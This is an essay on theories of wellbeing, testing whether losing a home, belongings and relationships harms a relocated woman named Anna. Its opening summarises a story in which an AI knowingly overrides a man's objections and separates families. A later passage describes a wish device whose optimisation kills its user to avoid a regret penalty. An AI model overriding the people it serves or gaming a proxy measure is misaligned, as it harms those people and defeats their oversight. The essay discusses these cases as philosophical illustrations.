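# Wellbeing and the Extended Self: Whether Losing Possessions and Relationships Harms a Person, and How an AI System Could Miss It

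## A person moved to a better place: the case and the terms

Wellbeing, as philosophers use the word, is how well a person's life goes for her, as distinct from how moral, useful or admirable that life is. Most people would say that a home, treasured belongings and close relationships contribute a great deal to it, but philosophers disagree about how. These things may be part of what makes a life go well, or they may matter only because they tend to make people feel good, in which case anything that produced the same feeling could replace them. Some writers go further and count certain possessions, places and people as parts of the person herself. The disagreement matters in practice when someone is relocated, because a move can improve her housing, health and safety while taking away nearly everything she was attached to. Whoever arranges the move, whether a relative, a government office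 or a computer program, needs some view of what she has lost.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes an extreme version of such a move in his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009). A man named Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars. His old scars have faded, and the tip of his left ring finger, lost to a knife years ago, has grown back. His wedding ring and the groove it wore in that finger are gone. A withered figure explains that it is an AI whose maker wished for people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including never wanting to lie or tamper with human minds. It has stopped Stephen's ageing and settled him in a mild country where food is easy to gather. It has also concluded that purpose-made companions could make men and women happier than they could make each other, so it has sent all the men to one place and all the women to another. Stephen's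 wife Helen and daughter Lisa are healthy and will live long, happy lives, but he will not see them for decades, and the AI tells him that Helen will not stay faithful that long.

The machine knows that Stephen objects and can predict every argument he will make. It also knows that people would have wanted a different machine had they foreseen the result. It proceeds anyway because no precaution on the list covers a person's refusal. It forecasts that humanity will be considerably happier from about a week later. One precaution requires the machine to end itself once ninety per cent of humanity has asked for its death. The requests reach that threshold while Stephen is still in the cell, but the machine's arrangements stay in place after it ends itself.

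Readers disagree about whether this is a failure. In *[SEQ RERUN] Failed Utopia #4-2*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter is somewhat exasperated that others praise the story's world as a great utopia, and reads it as one of countless possible illustrations of an AI that its makers got almost right. The story is a poor test because it changes so much at once. Without being asked, Stephen regains his youth, loses his family and is given a companion who is five minutes old, so a simpler case is easier to reason about.

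### Anna's move

Anna is 72 and has lived in the same house for forty years. She keeps notebooks, which she has annotated over the decades, and several boxes of photographs. Her sister lives next door, and Anna sings in a choir once a week. A housing service moves her to another city, into a flat that is warmer than the house and much safer for someone her age. The notebooks and photographs never arrive, and her sister and the choir stay behind.

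Anna's case can continue in three ways. In the first, she is still grieving a year later (the grieving Anna). In the second, she is content after a year (the adapted Anna). She sleeps better, likes the flat, has got to know some neighbours, and can say exactly what she lost.

The deceived Anna is also content, but for a different reason. The housing service has given her perfect replicas without telling her. The notebooks on her shelf have the same marginal notes in what looks like her own handwriting. The woman next door looks and talks like her sister and has the right memories, and the choir sounds as it always did. Anna believes they all came with her. Replacing a sister this way is far-fetched, though replacing a box of photographs is much less so. The case is useful because Anna's days feel to her just as they would have with the originals.

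### Wellbeing and what it is easily confused with

Wellbeing is about what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, separates wellbeing from four other things that people mean by the quality of a life, and all of these can differ in Anna's case. Material welfare is the quality of the conditions someone lives in, which the flat plainly raises. Experiential quality is what the life is like from the inside. A life has worthiness when it is admirable or does good elsewhere. If Anna moved so that her sister no longer had to nurse her, that would be to her credit, whether or not it was good for her. A life is choiceworthy when there is most reason to choose it, all things considered, which could be true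 of Anna's sacrifice even if it made her own life worse.

Experiential quality is the term that causes trouble, because many people equate it with wellbeing. Scanlon thinks that a man who is happy only because he doesn't know his devoted friends are deceiving him has a life that is worse for him than the life of a man with true friends. He also makes the more modest point that this view is coherent. If it is, then the claim that wellbeing is how life feels needs an argument, and a definition can't settle the dispute about the deceived Anna.

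Heathwood (2014), in *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, also distinguishes wellbeing from excellence and meaning. Someone with an amazing talent for basketball may find the game boring and get nothing out of it. Anna could likewise be the best alto in her choir and be no better off for singing there.

Scanlon also doubts that people have much use for the concept of wellbeing in running their own lives, and he has a point. Anna, deciding whether to move, would think about her sister and the stairs. He thinks the concept is more useful to a third party, such as a benefactor. The housing service and Stephen's machine are both in that position.

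### Goods, harms, preferences and proxies

An instrumental good is good for a person only because of what it leads to. Wealth is the usual example, and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses it; Heathwood uses medicine. Anna's heating is a clear case, since nobody would want it for its own sake. A constitutive good is itself part of a person's wellbeing. Anna's friendship with her sister is the most promising candidate, though whether it qualifies is disputed. Some goods are hard to classify. Heathwood holds that even bodily health is merely instrumental, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that one might call it a constituent of wellbeing.

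For relationships, it will also matter whether something affects a person's wellbeing or is part of it. If Anna gets bad news about her sister next door, her own life may go worse without her sister's wellbeing being part of hers.

Harm comes in two sizes. A pro tanto harm is a harm in one respect, which gains in other respects may outweigh. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, gives the case of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal: the goal and the bonus pay may leave her better off, and the ankle is a harm all the same. If losing the choir is bad for Anna at all, it is at least a pro tanto harm, however good the flat is. An overall harm leaves a person worse off on balance than she would otherwise have been. Write W(move) for Anna's lifetime wellbeing if the service moves her, and W(stay) for what it would have been if the service had not. Then the move harms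 her overall exactly when

W(move) < W(stay).

Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls it probably the most widely held account of harm, but argues against it. One well-known difficulty is that whether something harms you depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose you punch me and break my nose, but if you hadn't, someone would have hit me with a baseball bat and hurt me more. On the comparative account, your punch benefits me. Similarly, if a flood was about to destroy Anna's house and everything in it, a move that lost her notebooks could still benefit her overall. That may be right about her life as a whole, but it gives no reason to think that losing the notebooks was harmless.

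The inequality also assumes that different kinds of gains and losses can be compared on one scale. People do seem to make such comparisons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone might accept or refuse a highly paid job after weighing it against living many miles from friends and family. The example doesn't show that the weighing is precise, and it surely isn't when the gain is warmth and the loss is a sister.

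"Preference" can mean different things. Economists came to infer people's preferences from their choices, partly because pleasure and pain are private and hard to measure. If Anna signs a transfer form, she prefers the flat in this behavioural sense. Heathwood distinguishes this from wanting something because it genuinely appeals to you, and he thinks that only satisfying wants of the second kind makes anyone better off. Anna might sign because the stairs have begun to frighten her, even though the home that appeals to her is one beside her sister. A third sense is informed preference, which is what she would want if she reasoned well and knew the relevant facts, including that the boxes would go missing.

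A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the thing that matters. The housing service might ring Anna every month to ask how satisfied she is with her life, from nought to ten, and then arrange its moves to raise the average answer. An outcome can score well on a proxy without being what anyone wanted. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with an imaginary device that resets time until events score highly on whatever function its user has defined. The device has a regret button, and every function automatically includes a huge penalty for pressing it. The device then produces a future in which a burning beam crushes the user before he can press the button. Anna's monthly score is a milder case, but the adapted Anna, the deceived Anna and a woman who had lost nothing could all answer eight.

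### The theories and the questions

Most philosophers sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists only in pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that what she wants comes about. Objective-list theory is the view that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Something in the grieving Anna's life can count as bad under all three theories, but the theories differ about the other two Annas.

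People discussing cases like Anna's tend to conflate several questions, but answering one does not settle the others.

Whether the loss is bad for her in itself depends on whether the house, the notebooks, her sister's company and the choir were constitutive goods, meaning parts of her wellbeing. If they were only instrumental, a new choir and friendly neighbours with the same effects would leave her no worse off.

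Whether Anna has lost part of herself is a separate question from whether the loss is bad for her. One can hold that a friendship is good for Anna in itself and still think it absurd to call her sister a part of Anna. She could also lose part of herself without being much worse off. Perhaps the marginal notes were part of her memory, and she lost that part with the boxes, but she would never have opened them again and her life goes on much as before.

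Anna's contentment after she has adapted may not cancel the loss. Her good mood might show that other things have made up for what she lost, or only that she has stopped minding.

An optimising system picks whichever option scores highest on some measure. Whether it could detect Anna's loss depends on what it records as well as on what is true of her. A service that logs room temperature, falls and satisfaction has no entry for a sister, though one that talked to Anna before the move might well have one. Detecting the loss would not be enough to prevent it, because Stephen's machine understood his attachment to Helen perfectly and separated them anyway.

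### Harming Anna and wronging her

Much of what disturbs people about Stephen's case is that nobody asked him. That is a complaint about how the machine treated him, and it can hold whether or not he is worse off. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses Arthur Ripstein's case of an intruder who lets himself into your home without damaging the locks, naps in your bed in a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and leaves everything clean. He clearly wrongs you, though he does you no harm in any ordinary sense. A housing service that moved Anna without asking would wrong her in much the same way, even if the new flat were better for her in every respect.

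It is less obvious why it would. The philosopher David Owens answers that people have an interest in it being true that others wrong them by acting without their consent. Healey objects that Owens has only named what needed explaining. He sketches an alternative on which a person's interests in privacy and autonomy support general principles about what others may do, and whoever breaks such a principle wrongs her, whether or not the breach harms her on that occasion. This seems the better explanation, since it doesn't depend on finding a hidden injury in every harmless trespass.

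We can also harm others without wronging them, a claim that *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) takes as a starting point. Anna might agree to the move, knowing what it involves, and then find life without her sister worse than she expected. Because she consented, she may have no complaint against anyone, but she would still be worse off.

The wrong and the harm may overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism, roughly, as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. It counts lying as a clear case of interference, so the deceived Anna has a grievance about the replicas even if they do her no harm. But if making one's own decisions is itself part of a person's good, then overriding Anna's choice is a pro tanto harm as well as a wrong, and no survey of her health, income and mood could show by itself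 that the move had left her better off. The cleanest way to isolate what the lost things were worth to her is therefore to imagine that she agreed to go, and to ask how much losing her sister's company and the notebooks still harms her.

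## What theories of wellbeing say about losing possessions and relationships

Suppose Anna agreed to go. Hedonists would measure her loss entirely by its effect on her experience. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker defines a pleasure as an experience that someone finds attractive solely for how it feels. Most hedonists weigh each pleasure or pain by its intensity and duration, then add them up to get the value of a life (Raibley 2010, *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*).

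For a hedonist, the grieving Anna is plainly worse off in one respect. The adapted Anna had some bad months, which still count against her lifetime total of pleasure, and she misses out on whatever pleasure her sister and the choir would have kept giving her. If the flat and the new neighbours more than make up for both, the move has benefited her overall. The deceived Anna has lost nothing, because her days feel just as they would have otherwise. Hooker's example is an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life investigating a child's disappearance and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved the case. A hedonist has to accept that the failure did not in itself make her life worse.

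According to life-satisfaction theories, a person is well off when she judges that she is satisfied with her life. This judgement can differ from how she feels, so Anna might be cheerful most days and still think that her life has gone downhill. Raibley objects that some people rarely or never take stock of their lives, and that people who do can get it wrong. The second objection matters more here. As Hooker observes, someone can feel satisfied with her life while being deluded about nearly everything in it. The deceived Anna gives her life eight out of ten partly because she falsely believes that her sister lives next door.

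Some defenders, such as Valerie Tiberius and Alicia Hall, therefore give authority to judgements of life satisfaction that are informed and rest on values that new information would not undermine. Badhwar discusses their version in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*. On this version, the replicas could probably count as a loss, but then how satisfied Anna feels no longer determines how well she is doing.

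### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard case against any theory on which only a person's mental states matter. In his 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers his 1989 version, in which you enter for the rest of your life and don't remember having done so. Everyone else may use the machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If only experience matters, you should plug in, but most people say they wouldn't.

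Their refusal doesn't prove that contact with reality is good for anyone, because most people can value something that has no value in itself. The encyclopedia suggests a better form of the argument, which is that the value of contact with reality best explains why so many people care about it. So hedonists have looked for other explanations, and several philosophers have run experiments to test them.

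In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Philosophers don't seem to be much better at accepting the set-up. The encyclopedia cites a 2018 study by Löhr in which such failures of imagination affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

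Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter the experience machine because of status quo bias, a reluctance to give up the life they already have. In a 2010 experiment, he told students that they had been living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to unplug. Each version of the question went to 24 students. Only 3 chose reality when life outside was a maximum security prison. Half stayed in the machine even when life outside was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared a great deal about reality for its own sake, Monaco should have been an easy choice. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends this reading and adds that risk aversion may also play a part.

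The reversed cases make the machine the status quo, so the same bias now favours the machine. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking his students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had enjoyed himself mostly in the machine. Boris had to choose one for good and would forget having chosen. Of about eighty students, 54.5 per cent recommended the machine, compared with 16 per cent who would have plugged in themselves in Nozick's original case.

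*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of workshop slides, breaks that rise of roughly 40 points into three steps. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and neutralising the status quo for the last 12. So status quo bias seems to drive part of the refusal, but it explains less than a third of the rise.

Boris's life in the machine was also much more fun than his life outside. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone who values both pleasure and reality could still recommend the machine because the extra pleasure was so great. He therefore rewrote the case to make both lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality for Boris. Hedonists should have been indifferent, but only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference. Of the eight who chose the machine,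 seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight. It can't show how much, since even a slight preference would break a tie. Still, it bears more directly than the other experiments on the case where Anna is deceived.

Reality may also matter to people largely because other people are in it. Basil Smith objected to De Brigard's experiment on the grounds that someone who unplugs loses her existing relationships, and that wanting to keep them may be rational. Weijers reports a test of this idea in his slides. When he offered 140 online participants a permanent place in a machine, 58 per cent turned it down. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines and would be out of contact either way, and only 32 per cent of this group turned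 it down. Both groups knew that the machine would supply enhanced versions of the people they loved, so both could have had the pleasures of company there. The study is unreviewed, and the machine was far more enjoyable than reality in both versions. Still, it suggests that many people value reality for the actual people in it, and Anna loses those people when replicas replace them.

### Getting what one wants

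Desire-satisfaction theories can count that loss directly. In the version that Heathwood sets out, each satisfied desire is a benefit and each frustrated one a harm, and the size of either depends on how strong the desire is, so that

W = (total strength of satisfied desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires).

Desire theorists disagree about what it takes to satisfy a desire. Raibley distinguishes three answers: what the person wants must be the case, the person must know that it is, or the person need only believe that it is. Suppose Anna's wish for her sister to live next door has an arbitrary strength of 10. If her sister had stayed, the wish would have contributed +10 to Anna's wellbeing under all three answers.

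After the deception, the versions of desire theory give different answers. If only the facts count, the wish now contributes −10, and she is 20 worse off even though she never feels it. If desires count only when the person knows how things stand, the wish contributes nothing, and she is 10 worse off. If belief is enough, she still gets her +10 and is no worse off. Raibley attributes this last version to Heathwood. Whether desire theory explains what is wrong with deception therefore depends on the version.

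Anna's wish to keep her own house works in the same way. Desire theory doesn't treat relationships as special, so if she wanted the house more than she wanted her sister's company, losing the house would harm her more. It also matters exactly what she wants, because a replica that could satisfy a wish for a talkative neighbour who looks like her sister can't satisfy a wish for her sister.

The adapted Anna is harder to assess. If she still wants her old life, its absence counts against her new life, however content she feels. If she has stopped wanting it, her desires before and after the move conflict. Scanlon notes that it seems natural to let the later desire decide. That would be easy to justify if satisfying a desire benefited people through the pleasure of knowing they had got what they wanted, but desire theorists generally deny this. Another worry is that the later desire may be an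 adaptive preference, formed by shrinking her wants to fit what was left.

Desires can also rest on ignorance. Heathwood gives the example of a man who craves cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a serious allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists respond by counting a person's informed desires instead of her actual ones. Anna consented to move to the flat, and the move satisfied her actual desire. But if she had known about the boxes, she might have wanted to stay, or at least to carry the notebooks herself.

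Desire theories have a problem of scope, even if they count only informed desires, because people want many things that seem to have nothing to do with how well their own lives go. In Parfit's well-known example, you meet a stranger on a train who has what looks like a fatal disease. You sincerely want him to recover, and then you never think of him again. Years later he is cured, but you never hear of it. A theory that counts every satisfied desire implies that his cure makes your life go better. In a similar example, Scanlon admires a woman he has no connection with and wants her to succeed in her struggles. Knowing more about her might well strengthen his desire, but her success would still not improve his life.

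The usual reply is to count only desires about the person's own life. Anna's wish to live beside her sister clearly counts, because Anna is one of the two people it concerns. So does her wish to go on living in her own house. Her wish that the house stay standing after she has left is more like the wish about Parfit's stranger, and her wish that her sister be happy in another city falls in between. One could instead count a satisfied desire only if the person knows it has been satisfied. That excludes the wish about the stranger, but it also halves the deceived Anna's loss, as the arithmetic above shows. The first restriction looks better, even though it leaves some cases unclear.

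### Desires that belong to the self

Strength of desire is a poor guide to what matters to someone. Parfit imagines offering you a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but makes you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he will always supply. If satisfying strong desires makes a life go well, then, implausibly, you ought to accept. Raibley adds the example of a diner who strongly wants the waiter to come back with the ketchup. Similarly, Anna may want a warm bedroom on a January morning more intensely than she ever wants her sister next door. Adding up the felt intensity of her desires would then favour the flat. Raibley instead bases wellbeing on how far a person realises her values.

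Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, raises a problem for theories that base a person's good on her informed desires. If a theory corrects for one kind of mistake, it is hard to justify not correcting for others. Cathy doesn't want a cat because she wrongly believes that she is allergic. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting one. Another person might need some education to enjoy opera, or more patience to appreciate being a parent. A theory that corrects for all of this ends up basing a person's good on what she would want if she had considered life from the standpoint of every kind of person she could have become. Noggle imagines himself as a Jesuit monk and as a neo-Nazi, and sees no reason why these men's wishes should determine what is good for him.

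Noggle's solution is to let information and experience correct a person's peripheral desires but not her core ones. He describes her psychology as a web, with a few core desires at the centre supporting many peripheral ones. The core makes up her self, and it includes basic motives such as love and self-esteem, along with her central values and projects. Noggle means this as a psychological claim about who someone is, separate from the metaphysical question of whether she is numerically the same person over time. A desire belongs to the core if she can't imagine changing it without imagining a change in her identity.

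On this proposal, if living close to her sister is central to who Anna is, nobody can dismiss that wish by arguing that a wiser Anna would have cared less. Her wish to keep the house is peripheral if she would happily give it up on learning how warm the flat is, but it may be central if she has built forty years of her life around the place.

Noggle, however, thinks that core desires are usually very general and can be satisfied in many ways. If Anna's core desire is for companionship, then friendly neighbours might satisfy it, and her wish for this particular sister is only a means to it. He does allow core values and projects that are particular to individuals, and he mentions loyalty, which is difficult to transfer to a different sister. So his theory allows attachments to particular people to be part of the core, but doesn't guarantee that they are. Anyone who relies on it to protect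 Anna's relationships has to show that her attachments are part of her core.

Noggle also admits that there is no sharp line between core and periphery. If the move has gradually changed what Anna cares about most deeply, the question of whether she is better off starts to become the question of what kind of person it is best for her to be. He compares the first question to asking for a good move in chess, and the second to asking whether to play chess at all. That seems right, but it leaves his theory without a clear answer to whether Anna is better off if she has adapted and her core has changed.

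### Lists, perfection and capabilities

Desire theories also have to account for people who want strange things. Hooker mentions someone who wants a saucer of mud for its own sake, and it is hard to believe that getting one would benefit him. Objective-list theories avoid this problem by specifying which things are good for a person. Hooker's list contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He leaves out the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life, and he counts money as good only as a means to other things.

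To decide whether a candidate good belongs, he compares two lives for the same person that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of that good. If the life with more of it would be no better for her, the candidate fails. If it would be better, he then has to rule out that some other good explains the difference, such as the pleasure the candidate usually brings.

The deceived Anna and an Anna who stayed at home are nearly such a pair, since their pleasures are equal. If the Anna who stayed has the better life, pleasure can't be the reason. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of friendship, because the deceived Anna is also badly mistaken about the people around her. Hooker thinks knowledge of things closely connected to oneself can be an especially large benefit, so on his list she may have lost both friendship and knowledge.

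The same test can be applied to the house. If both Annas are equally warm and happy, with the same friends and the same control over their lives, but only one owns the house she has lived in for forty years, it is much less clear that the owner's life is better. Someone who feels that it is may be thinking of the memories attached to the rooms, or of having a front door that nobody else can open, but knowledge and autonomy may already cover those.

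Three other lists also mention relationships but not property or a home. Badhwar quotes one by Richard Arneson that includes sustained and deep relationships of friendship and love. Parfit's examples include having children and being a good parent. Heathwood, who rejects objective-list theories, names love and friendship among the natural candidates for such a list.

Perfectionists hold that a person's good consists in developing and exercising distinctively human capacities. Singing in a choir or keeping up a close friendship could count, but a house would matter only as a place to do these things. According to Badhwar, L. W. Sumner objects that someone can excel at developing these capacities and still find little satisfaction in it. Badhwar replies that this shows only that excellence isn't sufficient for wellbeing, which leaves open whether it is necessary.

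Property appears in Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, the things she thinks a just society must enable everyone to do and be. One of them is affiliation, the ability to live with and for others. Another is control over one's environment, which includes being able to hold land and movable goods on an equal basis with other people. She also lists the ability to form attachments to things as well as people.

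Capabilities are opportunities, however, and Anna keeps most of hers when she moves. She can still own a flat and fill it with new belongings, so losing a particular set of notebooks takes away no capability. Affiliation is more vulnerable, because at 72 and in a strange city she may find it hard to build close relationships again. Such a list is also probably not meant to capture everything that is good for a person. Scanlon makes this point about Amartya Sen's capability measures, which cover only the aspects of life that basic institutions have a responsibility to provide for. Two people could score the same on them even if one was much happier and more successful.

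### Goods that leave a person cold

Heathwood objects to objective lists because he thinks nothing can benefit someone who has no interest in it. He imagines Charlie, who reads in a philosophy journal that freedom helps make a life go well. Charlie moves to a state with higher speed limits after checking that he won't lose any of the other goods on the list. He never wants to drive faster and gets nothing else out of the move. Charlie concludes that he is no better off, and Heathwood agrees. Heathwood thinks a similar case could be constructed for any item on any objective list.

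The example is a little unfair, since an objective-list theorist could deny that a higher speed limit is an important kind of freedom. Friendship is harder for the theorist to explain. If Anna had never cared for her sister and had visited her only out of duty, it would be odd to insist that the visits were good for Anna in themselves.

Hybrid theorists accept the objection and require both the good and the person's response to it. On Kagan's account in *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009), being well off means taking pleasure in objective goods that one really has. Kagan has also argued that a benefit must change the person herself in some way, which is a difficulty for anyone who locates part of Anna's good outside her. Badhwar allows responses other than pleasure. She holds that close relationships and achievements are valuable in a human life whatever a particular person thinks of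 them, but that they become part of someone's wellbeing only if she has a favourable attitude towards them, such as enjoying them or finding them fulfilling.

This view fits the variants of Anna's case well. The deceived Anna has the enjoyment without the friendship, so she has lost something. The adapted Anna would have gone on enjoying her sister's company if she had stayed, so she too has lost something, despite her present good mood. Visits made out of duty to a sister she didn't love would not have counted toward her wellbeing.

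Hooker rejects the view that goods benefit a person only in combination, and he seems to be right about pleasure. Innocent pleasure from a trivial or mistaken source is still worth having, so Anna's cheerful evenings are good for her to some extent even though she is deceived. One can accept this and still hold that friendship benefits only people who care about it. That position seems more plausible than either a pure list theory or the view that pleasure benefits a person only when it is taken in something good.

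### How far relationships and possessions differ

Hedonists and life-satisfaction theorists treat both Anna's sister and her notebooks as means to a feeling or a judgement. Desire theorists also treat the two alike, but can count both as more than means if Anna wants them for their own sake. Objective list theories distinguish them, since they often include friendship or love but usually leave out possessions. Hybrid theories do too, because a person can enjoy her house a great deal without the house being one of the objective goods.

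On a list theory, possessions can still matter indirectly. Anna's notebooks may contain much of what she knows about her own past, and Hooker ranks self-knowledge above knowledge of general truths. But that gives her a reason to want the writing in them, which an accurate copy would preserve. To count the notebooks themselves as part of her good, one would need to appeal to her desires or find a closer connection between her and her things.

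In the table, "yes" means that the loss is at least a pro tanto harm.

| Theory | Grieving Anna | Adapted Anna | Deceived Anna | Can possessions count in themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | Only for distress felt and pleasure missed | No | No |
| Life satisfaction | Yes, if she judges her life less satisfactory | Not once her judgement recovers | No, unless the judgement must be informed | No |
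| Desire satisfaction, where the facts decide | Yes | Yes, while she still wants what she lost | Yes | Yes, if she wants them for their own sake |
| Desire satisfaction, where belief is enough | Yes | Yes, while she still wants what she lost | No | Yes, if she wants them for their own sake |
| Objective list | Yes | Yes, for lost friendship | Yes | Not on the lists above |
| Hybrid | Yes | Yes, for friendship she would have enjoyed | Yes | Only if they are on the list of goods |

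## Whether a person's good can depend on things outside her

Nobody denies that losing her sister's company could make Anna miserable. What philosophers dispute is whether the loss can be bad for her apart from anything it does to her mood, her health or her character. An old argument concludes that it can't:

1. A person's wellbeing consists in the state that she herself is in.
2. Her possessions and relationships are outside her.
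3. So losing them harms her only through what the loss does within her.

Hedonists accept this argument, since pleasure is a state of the person, but someone who cares more about health or good character could accept it too. Its defenders disagree about which inner states count. The Stoics counted only character, while Shelly Kagan, whose later hybrid theory came up above, allowed any state of the body or mind. Richard Kraut's *The Quality of Life* (2018) confines what is good for us to the mind, as Theunissen (2023) notes.

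If the argument is sound, the replicas have not harmed the deceived Anna. Anyone who rejects the argument has to deny one of two claims. Aristotle denies that wellbeing is an inner state, and the contemporary Aristotelian Daniel Russell denies that Anna's sister is outside her.

### The Stoics on losing everything

The Stoics' favourite example was Stilpo, a philosopher from Megara who had taught Zeno, the founder of their school. Seneca tells the story in his ninth letter to Lucilius. King Demetrius had captured Megara, and Stilpo had lost his wife and children. When the king asked whether he had lost anything, Stilpo said he had lost nothing, because he had all his goods with him. He meant his wisdom and character, which an army could not take from him.

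Seneca later applied the idea to himself. After the emperor Claudius banished him to Corsica in 41 CE, he wrote a consolation to his mother, Helvia, in which he describes exile as a mere change of place. He points out that much of Rome's population came from elsewhere and that whole peoples had migrated. He also says that the two best things a person has, his own virtue and the natural world that everyone shares, go with him wherever he is sent. The example of Rome's immigrants does show that living somewhere new needn't be bad, and Anna might love her new flat if her sister had moved into the one below. But what Seneca left behind may still have had value, and Helvia presumably minded being apart from him more than where he was living.

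The theory behind these stories is that virtue is sufficient for happiness. *Stoic Consolations* (Sherman, 2023) explains that the Stoics refused to call anything else good. They classed health, wealth, buildings and even one's homeland as "indifferents", which can neither create nor destroy anyone's happiness. Some indifferents are still preferred, and a wise person will normally choose health over sickness because health accords with nature. Anna may therefore try hard to keep her house. If she loses it anyway, her happiness depends only on how well she chose and how well she bears the result.

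On this theory, Anna's grief is a mistake. Chrysippus, the school's third head, analysed each emotion as two judgements: that something good or bad is at hand, and that a certain response to it is fitting. Anna judges that something bad has happened to her, which the Stoics think is false. They recognised healthy versions of desire, fear and pleasure, but not of distress, because only vice would justify distress and a wise person has no vice. They excused involuntary tears, which come before any judgement.

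The Stoics also had exercises to prevent the mistake. Epictetus recommends starting with something trivial. If you are fond of a jug, he says, you should tell yourself that it is a jug you are fond of, and then you won't be troubled when it breaks. In the same passage of his *Handbook*, he advises you to tell yourself, when you kiss your wife or child, that you are kissing a human being, so that you won't be troubled if they die. Most readers will accept this advice only for the jug. But the doctrine gives no reason to treat the two cases differently, since a child is as much outside a person's character as a jug is.

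Cicero tried these remedies after his daughter Tullia died in 45 BCE and found that they didn't help. He complained that persuading a bereaved man that only shameful conduct is bad cures his lack of wisdom but not his grief. He preferred an approach from Chrysippus that tries to change how the mourner responds without disputing that something terrible has happened, though he said even that was a lot to ask. This is an objection to Stoicism as therapy, and the doctrine could still be true, but the approach Cicero preferred works only by setting aside the claim that there was no real loss.

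Seneca wasn't consistent either. After a fire destroyed Lyon in a single night, he wrote sympathetically about a friend from the city who was badly shaken. He also admitted that he had wept without restraint for another friend, Annaeus Serenus. Sherman concludes that Stoicism can leave room for grief, but that denying there are any real losses puts too much trust in the Stoics' odd revaluation of things.

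She seems to be right, because the main attraction of the revaluation is stability. Aristotle had combined virtue with external goods without explaining how the two fit together, and the Stoics wanted a happiness that luck couldn't upset. That is a good reason to hope the Stoics are right, but it isn't evidence that they are. They also need to explain why anyone should prefer her sister's company if having it is in no way good for her. Their answer is that it accords with nature, but on Sherman's reading they never fully worked that answer out.

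### Kagan on a person and her life

Kagan (1992) reaches a similar conclusion without asking anyone to stop grieving. *The Limits of Well-Being* follows a debate in which philosophers expand wellbeing from pleasure to other mental states and then to facts outside the mind, but find that they have gone too far and must narrow it again. One premise that supports narrowing it is that a person just is a body and a mind. The journal first misprinted this as the claim that a person is a collection of mental states, and corrected it in an *Erratum* in the next issue. On the misprinted version, bodily health could not be part of anyone's wellbeing.

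The other premise is that anything of ultimate benefit to a person must change her intrinsic properties, a claim by Kagan that Chappell (2005) quotes in *Welfare and the Good Life*. Intrinsic properties are those she has in herself, such as her blood pressure or a feeling of contentment. Her relational properties depend on how she stands to other things. If a woman's husband dies at sea, she becomes a widow at that moment, though nothing in her body or mind changes until the news arrives. Kagan thinks such a change can't ultimately benefit a person, because "there would be nothing in it for him". The same reasoning applies to harms.

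Together, the premises imply that only changes in Anna's body and mind can make her better or worse off. Her grief and her warmer bedroom both count, but living in the same street as her sister counts only for its effects on her body and mind.

Kagan leaves open whether other things matter. He observes in a footnote that a person's life contains more than facts about her body and mind, so her being well off could be different from her life going well. In *Me and My Life* (1994), he develops this suggestion, arguing that philosophers have confused the two and that different standards may apply to them.

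Kagan's best-known example is a deceived businessman who is wrong about his wife, his friends and his accomplishments, and who dies without finding out. *Deceived Businessman* (Weijers, 2017) presents the case as a comparison between two successful men whose lives feel exactly the same from the inside, although one life involves a great deal of deception. Many people judge that the deceived man had the worse life. Kagan's distinction allows them to say so while denying that the man himself was worse off, since the deception never affected him.

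The deceived Anna is in the same position. Her body is as warm and her mind as contented as they would have been with the originals. Her beliefs about her neighbour are now false, but that is a relational fact, because it depends on who the neighbour is. So on Kagan's account she is no worse off, but her life has become worse, because it included a sister for seventy years and now includes an impostor. The distinction also helps with the adapted Anna, who may be doing very well now even though her life contains a close relationship that was cut short.

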